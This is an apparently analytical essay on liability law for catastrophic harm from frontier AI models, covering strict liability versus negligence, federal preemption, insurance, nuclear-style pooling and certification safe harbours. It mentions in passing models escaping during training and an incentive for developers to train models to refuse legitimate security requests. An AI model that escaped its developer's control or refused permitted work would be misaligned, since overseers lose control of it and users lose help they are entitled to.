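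If a small company had removed the model's safeguards, the original developer would be worse off. The small company has never trained a frontier model, so it owes nothing under the ARCH bill, although its victims could still sue it for negligence. Universities are exempt too. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay for the resulting mistakes, but the bill could if they killed 100 patients in a year.

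A developer that publishes its weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of models derived from it, within five years of release. Developers that keep their weights private would be liable without that time limit, whether or not the harm was foreseeable. This difference is odd if the institute thinks open release is riskier. A court might read the five-year rule as an addition to the general rule, in which case developers that publish their weights would still be liable after five years.

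#### Who would be exempt

Under the bill, ordinary users and companies that use, host, resell or build on a model would not be liable. A data centre operator would be exempt if it was independent of the developer and did not direct or materially shape the model's design, training, evaluation or release. Amazon could therefore rent chips to Anthropic, and even invest in it, without taking on this liability. Google could not claim the exemption for data centres that supplied computing power for its own models.

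The line is less clear for partners that help make decisions. The estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son after his conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board with OpenAI. If so, Microsoft might have shaped the release enough to lose the exemption for computing providers. A court would still have to find that Microsoft was itself a frontier developer before holding it liable.

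The exemption for data centres also means that an operator would be liable only for negligence if spies stole a model from its badly guarded building and used it to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to pay whether or not it was careless. Normally the developer could require the operator by contract to cover such losses, but the bill voids any contract that requires somebody other than a frontier developer to indemnify one. The institute wants to stop developers from pushing liability onto small customers, but the same clause protects a careless operator worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

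Read literally, the clause would also void liability insurance, because an insurer is a party other than a frontier developer that promises to indemnify one. This effect is almost certainly unintended, and a court might well read in an exception. Many state laws that restrict indemnities in building contracts expressly exempt insurance, and a legislature that adopted the ARCH bill should do the same.

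The bill would also cover harm far outside the state that passes it. It would apply if the harm occurred in the state, injured a resident, or was caused by a model that people could use there. Vermont's version could in theory govern a disaster in Brazil caused by a model available in Vermont, though American courts would probably refuse to apply it to an event with so little connection to the state.

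### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, even though other people get much of the benefit. Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion from a model, other people would gain $5 billion, and the expected harm is $2 billion. Releasing the model would leave society $4 billion better off. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would pay nothing for the harm if it took reasonable care, so it would release the model.

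With these profits and risks, strict liability gives the better result when the outside benefits are below $1 billion, and negligence does when they are above it. If other people would gain only $500 million, for example, the release would leave society $500 million worse off. Strict liability would prevent it, but under negligence a careful developer would still go ahead unless a court considered the release itself careless. Nobody can measure the outside benefits of a general-purpose model in advance, but Ramakrishnan expects them to be large, as they were for computers and the internet.

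One reply is that a business should close if its profits cannot cover the damage it does. An English judge said so in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a dangerous machine. Ramakrishnan answers that not every useful product earns enough profit to survive such a rule, and that liability has probably driven vaccines off the market.

Shavell and Weil's better reply is to keep strict liability and pay developers for the outside benefits. In the example, any subsidy above $1 billion would make the release worthwhile. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could work out the right amount. He also points out that a general subsidy would not affect how a model answers particular questions. Suppose a security engineer asks for code that a criminal could also use. On average, each answer earns the developer 10 cents, benefits other people by $10 and does $1 of expected harm. A strictly liable developer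 loses 90 cents per answer, even if the government pays it $5 billion a year regardless of what the model answers, so it trains the model to refuse. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would change the developer's decision, and no agency could set a price for every kind of question people ask.

This is a strong argument against strict liability for everything a model does, but a weaker one against strict liability for catastrophes alone. Under the broader rule, a developer would have to pay if someone learned to code from its model and used those skills to steal cryptocurrency. Under the narrower rule, a developer that expects to earn $20 billion from a model and pay $2 billion for catastrophes will still release the model, and it will have good reason to reduce the $2 billion. Strict liability stops the release only if the expected cost of catastrophes exceeds the developer's expected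 profit, and a model that dangerous should probably require permission to release anyway.

Ramakrishnan also considers a narrower rule that would cover only abnormally dangerous abilities. Designing a new pathogen would clearly qualify and sending emails quickly would not, but he sees no clear line between running a cyberattack without human help, finding flaws in sophisticated code and finding flaws in simple code. Defenders need the same skills as attackers, so releasing a model with hacking skills may prevent more harm than it causes. The ARCH bill largely avoids drawing this line, because its liability depends mainly on how much harm occurred. But it adds up small harms over a year, which brings back the problem of ordinary answers. Limiting the bill to single events, or to harms with a common cause such as one flaw in one model, would remove most of Ramakrishnan's objection.

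#### Evidence and incentives to look away

Both strict liability and negligence can discourage a developer from studying its own models, because its test results may later help a victim prove causation. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this worse. The developer's logs may show what a criminal did with a model on its servers, but there may be no record if he downloads the weights. A strictly liable developer might therefore prefer to release the weights, even though this is riskier. Negligence would create the same temptation, but a jury could hold the choice against the developer.

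The figures in the $200 million example support him. If publishing the weights reduced the victims' chance of tracing the harm from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, a developer under strict liability would stop taking the precaution, while one facing a well-informed negligence court would keep taking it. Strict liability would work better if the law also required developers to keep records and let outsiders inspect them.

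Ramakrishnan would change negligence law to make it easier for victims to prove their case. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. This would remove much of strict liability's practical advantage over negligence when the model itself misbehaves, but would help victims less when a criminal misuses a model that worked as designed.

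Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan wants regulation that applies before harm occurs, as he did when he wrote with van der Merwe and Anderljung. Officials or neutral experts would check that developers investigate their models' risks.

### Whether federal law would block a state act

If a state passed the ARCH bill, Congress might later displace it. The two main federal texts differ sharply in which state laws they would displace.

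The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. None of these areas includes paying damages after a catastrophe, so the ARCH bill would probably survive, although a state court could not use it to order a developer to accept outside audits.

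A later clause makes an exception to the ban for state regulation of the use of AI, as long as it places no substantive obligations on developers over training or release. An exception does not normally widen a ban, so this condition would be weak support for a developer arguing that the ban is broader. The Act also gives verifiers immunity from most lawsuits and gives developers none, which suggests that its drafters expected people to keep suing developers.

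The developer's remaining argument would be that state liability conflicts with the federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. The FRONTIER Act also leaves developers some choice about how to reduce risk, but strict liability would preserve that choice and only make them pay if it failed. The revision that Trahan is preparing would further strengthen the state's position by allowing stricter state laws to stand.

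#### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, is a much bigger threat to the ARCH bill. They later split it into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, but a future Congress could bring back its approach to state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity as one of the sponsors' aims.

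For three years, the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that development covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

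The ARCH bill would be vulnerable on either approach. It names development and training as the dangerous activity, and its purpose is to change how developers build their models. A state could reply that the bill only assigns the cost of harm and doesn't order anyone to do anything. But according to a Senate Commerce Committee document about an earlier proposal to displace state AI laws, the Supreme Court has read "regulating" to include the common law and statutes that let people sue.

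The state's best argument would rest on the draft's exceptions. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the draft expressly preserves common-law remedies, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that these include product liability claims. Ana could therefore still sue for negligence. The ARCH bill uses a common-law category when it calls frontier development abnormally dangerous, so a state could argue that the bill's remedy also belongs to the common law. That argument looks weak, because the bill creates its own right to sue and describes itself as an additional basis for liability.

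A state legislature could make its law more likely to survive a court challenge by making developers liable for offering a model to the public, since the draft would leave states free to regulate distribution and use. The law would then not cover a model that escaped during training or one that a company used only internally. A court might still conclude that developers could comply only by training their models differently, and strike the law down.

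The draft would be less likely to block strict liability if it came from a state's highest court. If the court ruled in an ordinary lawsuit that developing frontier AI was abnormally dangerous, the victim's remedy would come from the common law, which the draft protects. The draft would thus leave strict liability to judges, who have been reluctant to extend it, and prevent legislatures from extending it.

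## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

A developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns, whatever the liability rule. If a disaster does harm L and the developer has assets A, it pays the smaller of the two. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when L exceeds A. The developer chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) × min(L, A), where p(x) is the probability of a disaster, and so ignores any harm above A.

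A $200 million precaution that halves a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion harm is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected harm by $250 million. Under strict liability, a developer with only $20 billion to lose expects to pay $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The developer skips the precaution because it costs more than the $100 million it would save. The developer would need at least $40 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

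Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability near insolvency, because a developer that proves it was careful pays nothing and survives. In the example, a developer with $20 billion would expect to pay $200 million in damages if it skipped the precaution and nothing if it took it. The precaution also costs $200 million, so a negligence rule would give any developer with more than $20 billion a financial reason to take it, as long as the court would notice the omission. Strict liability would require $40 billion.

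Negligence liability also fails when the possible harm is large enough relative to the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion in harm. Spending $10 million on safety would hold the risk at 1 per cent, $50 million would reduce it to 0.5 per cent, and $200 million to 0.1 per cent. He thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the two safer options, but his figures support this only for the $50 million option. With the cheapest measures, the developer's expected loss is at most $50 million, so it would not spend another $190 million to avoid that loss, even though doing so would reduce the expected harm to society by $1.8 billion.

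### What a leading developer could pay

Anthropic has published its finances because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*. The share sale raised about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together that is about $211 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent since June. It could therefore pay for the $50 billion harm, and would have good reason to take the precaution.

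The company could not pay for a pandemic that killed a million people. The $10 trillion of damages would be nearly 50 times its cash and five times the roughly $2 trillion at which investors valued it after its first day of trading. The $2 trillion is the better measure of what its owners have to lose, because bankruptcy would wipe out their shares as well as the cash. Victims could not count on collecting that much, since the share price depends on future sales, which a catastrophe might end.

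Other creditors would also want the money. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but others run for a decade. Victims also could not rely on being paid over time out of profits, because Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $16.96 billion.

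Smaller developers reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem particularly acute among early-stage companies selling AI-generated legal advice. A start-up with $100 million could afford to train a model using 10^25 operations, but the $200 million precaution would save it only $500,000 in expected damages.

### Making developers insure

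A developer with $20 billion has no financial reason to insure against a $50 billion loss. Insuring the last $30 billion would cost it at least $300 million (1 per cent) and would benefit only the victims, so the law would have to make this insurance compulsory.

Suppose the law requires cover for the full $50 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it. The precaution costs $200 million and saves $250 million in premiums, so the developer now takes it, even though it could not pay the damages itself.

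This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise the insurer must charge the same premium either way, and the developer saves nothing by taking it. Insurance then weakens the incentive, because an uninsured developer would save $100 million. For example, a precaution that worked equally well but cost $60 million would be worthwhile for the developer only if it were uninsured. The insurer could restore the $100 million incentive by making the developer pay the first $20 billion of any loss.

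A certificate could supply some of the missing information. An insurer could easily give a discount to a developer whose data centre had passed a break-in test at SL3. A year of research into deceptive models is harder to reward, because the insurer would need a licensed verifier, or experts of its own, to judge whether the research had reduced the risk.

The insurer must also estimate the risk. Car insurers learn from millions of crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. If an insurer cannot tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent risk, the fair premium for $50 billion of cover could be $500 million or $50 million. The insurer would need claims records from more than a thousand model-years to confirm that a precaution had halved a 1 per cent risk, so it would have to base any discount on engineering judgement.

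Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to model how accidents could happen, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. Trout adds that compulsory insurance would counter the winner's curse, the tendency for whoever most underestimates a risk to take it on. Insurers have a stronger reason to judge risks accurately than a verifier with legal immunity, because they lose their own money if they are wrong. But an insurer with $10 billion of capital could not pay a full claim on a $50 billion policy, so a regulator would have to check that insurers could cover the policies they sell.

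### What insurers offer now

Nobody sells insurance on that scale. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, quotes the head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, as saying that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but cannot get it. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, also warns investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

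The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, a thousandth of the harm in the example. The developer with $20 billion would need 400 such policies, with premiums that reflected its precautions, before the $200 million precaution paid for itself.

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but it does not extend this expectation to catastrophes.

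Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Berkley's exclusion, labelled "absolute" (Jones Day, 2026), would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI.

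In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard forms American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims. Its definition of generative AI, reproduced in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, applies to any trained system that can create content or responses, which would include every frontier language model.

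Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but does not require it to, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

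Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often state that they cover attacks involving AI, but the amounts are small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some policies also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake. A flaw in a widely used frontier model could cause linked claims on that scale.

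Insurers that do sell AI cover often test the system in simulations first, in effect an informal audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London market, links its insurance to AIUC-1, its own certification standard for AI agents. Some other policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, or exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. Simulations can measure how often a chatbot wrongly promises a refund, but not the chance that someone uses it to start an epidemic. Insurers do not yet appear to require a security certificate for a data centre's model weights, or a verifier's opinion, before covering a frontier developer.

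Insurers are much keener to cover the data centres themselves, because fires and floods have a long loss record. Aon calls insuring data centres the market's biggest ever opportunity.

### Minimum capital and industry pools

A law could instead require each developer to hold enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. The developer in the example would take the precaution if it had $40 billion in assets, and no insurer would have to estimate the risk.

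The money could earn interest. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cash earned more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026. But investors in a risky company expect a higher return than safe bonds pay. If the difference is six percentage points, holding an extra $20 billion would cost $1.2 billion a year, six times the price of the precaution. The developer would also have to keep the money out of reach of landlords and lenders, or it might be gone when victims needed it.

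*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes spreading the cost of such harm through a non-profit mutual, in which frontier developers would insure one another. The mutual would also sell some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If a catastrophe would still bankrupt the developer responsible, the rest of the industry would share the remaining liability.

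Members of a mutual would understand the technology better than any outside insurer, but sharing losses weakens each member's incentive to prevent them. If five developers split a $50 billion loss equally, each pays $10 billion. The precaution then saves the developer that takes it only $50 million, even less than it would save a $20 billion company on its own. The mutual would therefore have to inspect its members and charge the careless ones more, so rivals would have to open their safety work to inspectors they jointly employ. Five members is also a small pool, and a catastrophe that led governments to shut down AI services could ruin all of them just when they had to pay.

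### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear law combines compulsory insurance, an industry pool and a cap on liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors without a cap. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Damage to the public | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
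| Second layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 per cent more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The money could still arrive slowly. An owner pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years.

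No accident has exhausted the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers reimbursed lost wages and advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The premium for a site averaged about $1.5 million in 2025.

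The Act is better at compensating victims than at encouraging care. Reactor owners share the second layer equally per reactor, whoever was at fault. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the owner of the reactor where it happened would pay about $100 million beyond its insurance. It would pay nothing for damage above the cap. A $16.3 billion cap on AI liability would similarly weaken the incentive to take the $200 million precaution. Even a developer that had to pay the full $16.3 billion itself would save only about $82 million by taking it.

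#### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters say it guarantees compensation at little cost to the taxpayer. Both can be right, because the cap is worth something to owners even if no disaster happens. The uncovered harm could be large. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion.

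Economists have estimated the subsidy by multiplying the uncovered harm by its probability. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ so much because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of a very large accident, and the figure for AI would be far less reliable.

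A government that covered the harm above a cap could charge the developer a fee. In the example, it would cover $33.7 billion, and the precaution would reduce its expected cost by about $168 million. If it lowered the fee by that amount, the developer would save the full $250 million and take the precaution. The government would need the same inspections and estimates as a private insurer, but it could at least pay the claims.

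#### Inspection by insurers

Nuclear insurers also monitor plant safety. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, visit plants and recommend improvements. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the plants' owners control, insures them against damage to their own sites and takes account of the safety ratings that the industry's own institute gives each plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of this damage cover at each site, and only NEIL provides it, so a plant that lost its policy would breach federal rules.

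NEIL therefore has more power over its members than an AI insurer would have over a developer that could operate without cover. But NEIL works alongside a regulator that licenses every reactor and can shut it down, so its record is poor evidence that insurers could police developers by themselves.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The owners of 95 nuclear reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor. Five frontier developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same sum, which the largest could afford. But to cover a pandemic that caused $10 trillion in harm, each would have to pay $2 trillion.

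Nuclear insurers also have a much better record to work from. American reactors have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years, and a reactor changes little from one year to the next. A frontier developer may replace its model within months, and the new model may have dangerous abilities that the old one lacked.

A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, so the owner has good reason to prevent one even if it never pays a victim. A developer lacks this incentive when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, because the attack doesn't damage the model. A reactor accident is also easy to recognise because radiation can be measured, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and claimants may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

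AI also differs from nuclear power in how outsiders can misuse it. Price-Anderson covers some accidents caused by theft or sabotage, and *Catastrophic Liability* notes that nuclear operators remain liable for what third parties do if security was inadequate. It concludes that AI companies should likewise be responsible when others misuse their systems. The comparison works well for stolen model weights, which a developer can guard much as a plant guards its fuel. It works less well for misuse by customers, because AI companies give hundreds of millions of people access to their systems and nuclear plants don't give the public access to their fuel.

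Trout would adapt the nuclear rules by making developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Counting near misses would give insurers some of the loss record they lack. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. That would simplify insurance, because one policy would cover the whole loss. But it would also protect a data centre operator whose poor security let a thief copy the model.

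Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. Insurers are now introducing exclusions for AI, but no similar scheme exists to replace the lost cover.

### Personal liability for managers

A penalty for managers can work even when the company has too little to lose. The executive who decides whether to take the $200 million precaution would be spending the shareholders' money, so a small chance of prison may matter more to her than the cost.

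Price-Anderson has a version of this for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government can pay all the damages they owe, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so lawsuits do little to deter them. The law therefore lets the department fine contractors for safety violations, though it limits the fines on non-profit contractors to their management fees. Directors and employees who knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules can face criminal penalties.

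Fines and damages would deter AI executives less than prison, because companies buy directors-and-officers insurance that covers managers' personal liability. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse this cover when staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would encourage executives to act on warnings, but also to discourage staff from writing them down. A penalty for "knowing" violations has the same weakness, since an executive can avoid learning of a problem by not ordering a test. Legislators could reduce this problem by penalising executives who skip required tests or file false reports, because an inspector can discover these violations before anyone is harmed.

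## Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

A developer that fears lawsuits might agree to inspections if passing them protected it in court. Several scholars and legislators have proposed a trade in which the developer meets a standard that the law does not otherwise impose, and victims lose the right to sue it for certain harms. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour. The public gains only if the inspections prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

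### Ball's licensed certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the fullest version of the proposal to trade certification for protection from lawsuits. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature creates a commission, whose members might include the director of NIST and people appointed by Congress and the President. The commission licenses private bodies that have the skill to judge AI companies and are independent of the industry. It has no broad power to write rules, and he wants it to consider only how well an applicant could prevent physical injury and loss of property.

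Each private body then publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can apply to any body, or to none. If the developer meets the body's standards, the body certifies it and audits it once a year.

From then on, nobody could sue the developer over harm that other people do by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Without such misconduct, Ana, the hospital patient who lost her leg after a criminal wrote ransomware with a chatbot's help, would have no claim. The developer would remain liable if a model escaped from the developer's systems and did damage. It would also get no protection from claims under statutes such as consumer protection law, so states could still sue a company for deceiving customers about safety.

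The private body can withdraw a developer's certificate if the developer breaks the standards. The commission can revoke a private body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer that body certified then loses its protection from lawsuits.

Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, because nobody could run a network while paying for all the harm its customers cause. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

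The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because a developer trains its model to answer some requests and refuse others, while a phone company carries whatever its customers say. Ball's worry about juries is more persuasive, since no trial has yet established how much testing a reasonable developer would do.

### California's SB 813

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar scheme, sponsored by Fathom, in February 2025. The state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, and a certificate would be a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier.

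This went well beyond Ball's plan. It covered a model's own failures as well as misuse, and it protected companies that used a certified model as well as its developer. The committee's analysis gives the example of a taxi company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the taxi company or the developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, because knowing about them might make its conduct seem intentional.

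Oversight of the certifiers was weak. An applicant would audit its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not change the applicant's plan. The attorney general also had to designate at least one certifier, apparently even if no applicant was good enough.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume a certified developer had taken due care until the victim produced evidence to the contrary. The bill stalled in committee in May (Plural Policy, *SB 813*, 2025). When it came back, it no longer included the protection.

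Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, the FRONTIER Act's name for its verifiers. Developers do not have to hire one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Courts would probably have admitted such an audit as evidence anyway, so the bill, which originally offered near-total immunity, now changes little about who can sue.

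### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, offered developers protection without requiring a certificate. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on its tests at release. The bill did not require anyone outside the company to check either document. The protocol had to state whether and how the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could presumably comply by stating that it would use none.

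Under the Illinois General Assembly text, even these conditions would not apply to a new model if the developer expected it not to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also satisfy them by accepting the European Union's code for general-purpose AI or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The federal option would at least involve an outsider, but the agency would not have to approve of what it found.

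A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A careless developer would therefore have had to compensate the victims if such a weapon seriously injured 99 people, but not if it seriously injured 100.

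Ball suggests the opposite threshold as one way to soften his own plan. His safe harbour could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage, and shrink or disappear above that. This makes more sense than the Illinois version, because the largest developers could pay for many incidents well above $500 million, so they would still have a reason to prevent them.

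#### Supporters, opponents and outcome

OpenAI testified for the bill in the spring. According to Quartz (2026), a spokesperson said approaches like the bill's would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued for a federal framework rather than a patchwork of state rules. The bill would have lapsed once federal law imposed overlapping requirements.

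Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Weil objected that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for the most extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

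By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the safe harbour and had backed the bill because it would contribute to consistent national standards. She said that OpenAI had been silent on the safe harbour and that some people had mistaken its silence for an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept in full, since protection from liability was the bill's central provision and the safety documents were only the conditions for getting it.

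The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It does not appear to have moved since, and it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January.

Illinois passed a much stricter law instead. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the act. State officials enforce the law. Private citizens cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but victims would still have their ordinary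 claims.

### One attack under five rules

A certificate's legal effect can range from none to a complete bar on lawsuits. Ana's case shows how much the choice of effect matters. She has lost $3 million and cannot recover it from the criminal. Suppose she can prove that the attack would not have succeeded without the chatbot's help, so the only dispute is whether the developer took reasonable care. The chances of winning below are invented.

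| Effect of the certificate | Ana's chance of winning | Award if she wins | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $3 million | $1.8 million |
| Evidence of care | 50% | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Cap on damages of $1 million | 60% | $1 million | $0.6 million |
| Full immunity | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

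Ana and her insurers bear whatever the developer does not pay. Under the first three rules, she recovers everything or nothing, depending on the jury. Under the cap, she loses at least $2 million even if she proves the developer was careless. Under full immunity, she bears the whole loss.

Ordinary negligence law already treats a certificate as evidence, so denying it any legal effect would take an unusual rule requiring the jury to ignore it. Ana could counter that evidence by showing that the certifier never tested for ransomware.

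The strength of a presumption depends on its wording. Ana already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so a presumption that disappears as soon as she produces some evidence would hardly affect her. McNerney's 2025 version came close to this, since any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. The 40 per cent in the table is for a tougher rule that requires unusually strong evidence.

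These rules also affect whether the attack happens. Suppose similar attacks injure 100 patients like Ana each year, doing $300 million of harm. A filter costing $100 million a year would prevent half of these injuries, and so $150 million of harm, which makes it worth buying. Without the filter, the developer expects to pay $180 million a year if the certificate has no effect, $150 million if it counts as evidence, and $120 million if it creates a strong presumption. With the filter, courts would consider the developer careful, so it would owe nothing. It therefore buys the filter under all three rules.

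Under the $1 million cap, the developer expects to pay only $60 million a year without the filter, so it doesn't buy the filter. A $2 million cap would raise the expected payment to $120 million, and the developer would buy it. Under full immunity, the developer has no financial reason to buy the filter unless its certifier requires it.

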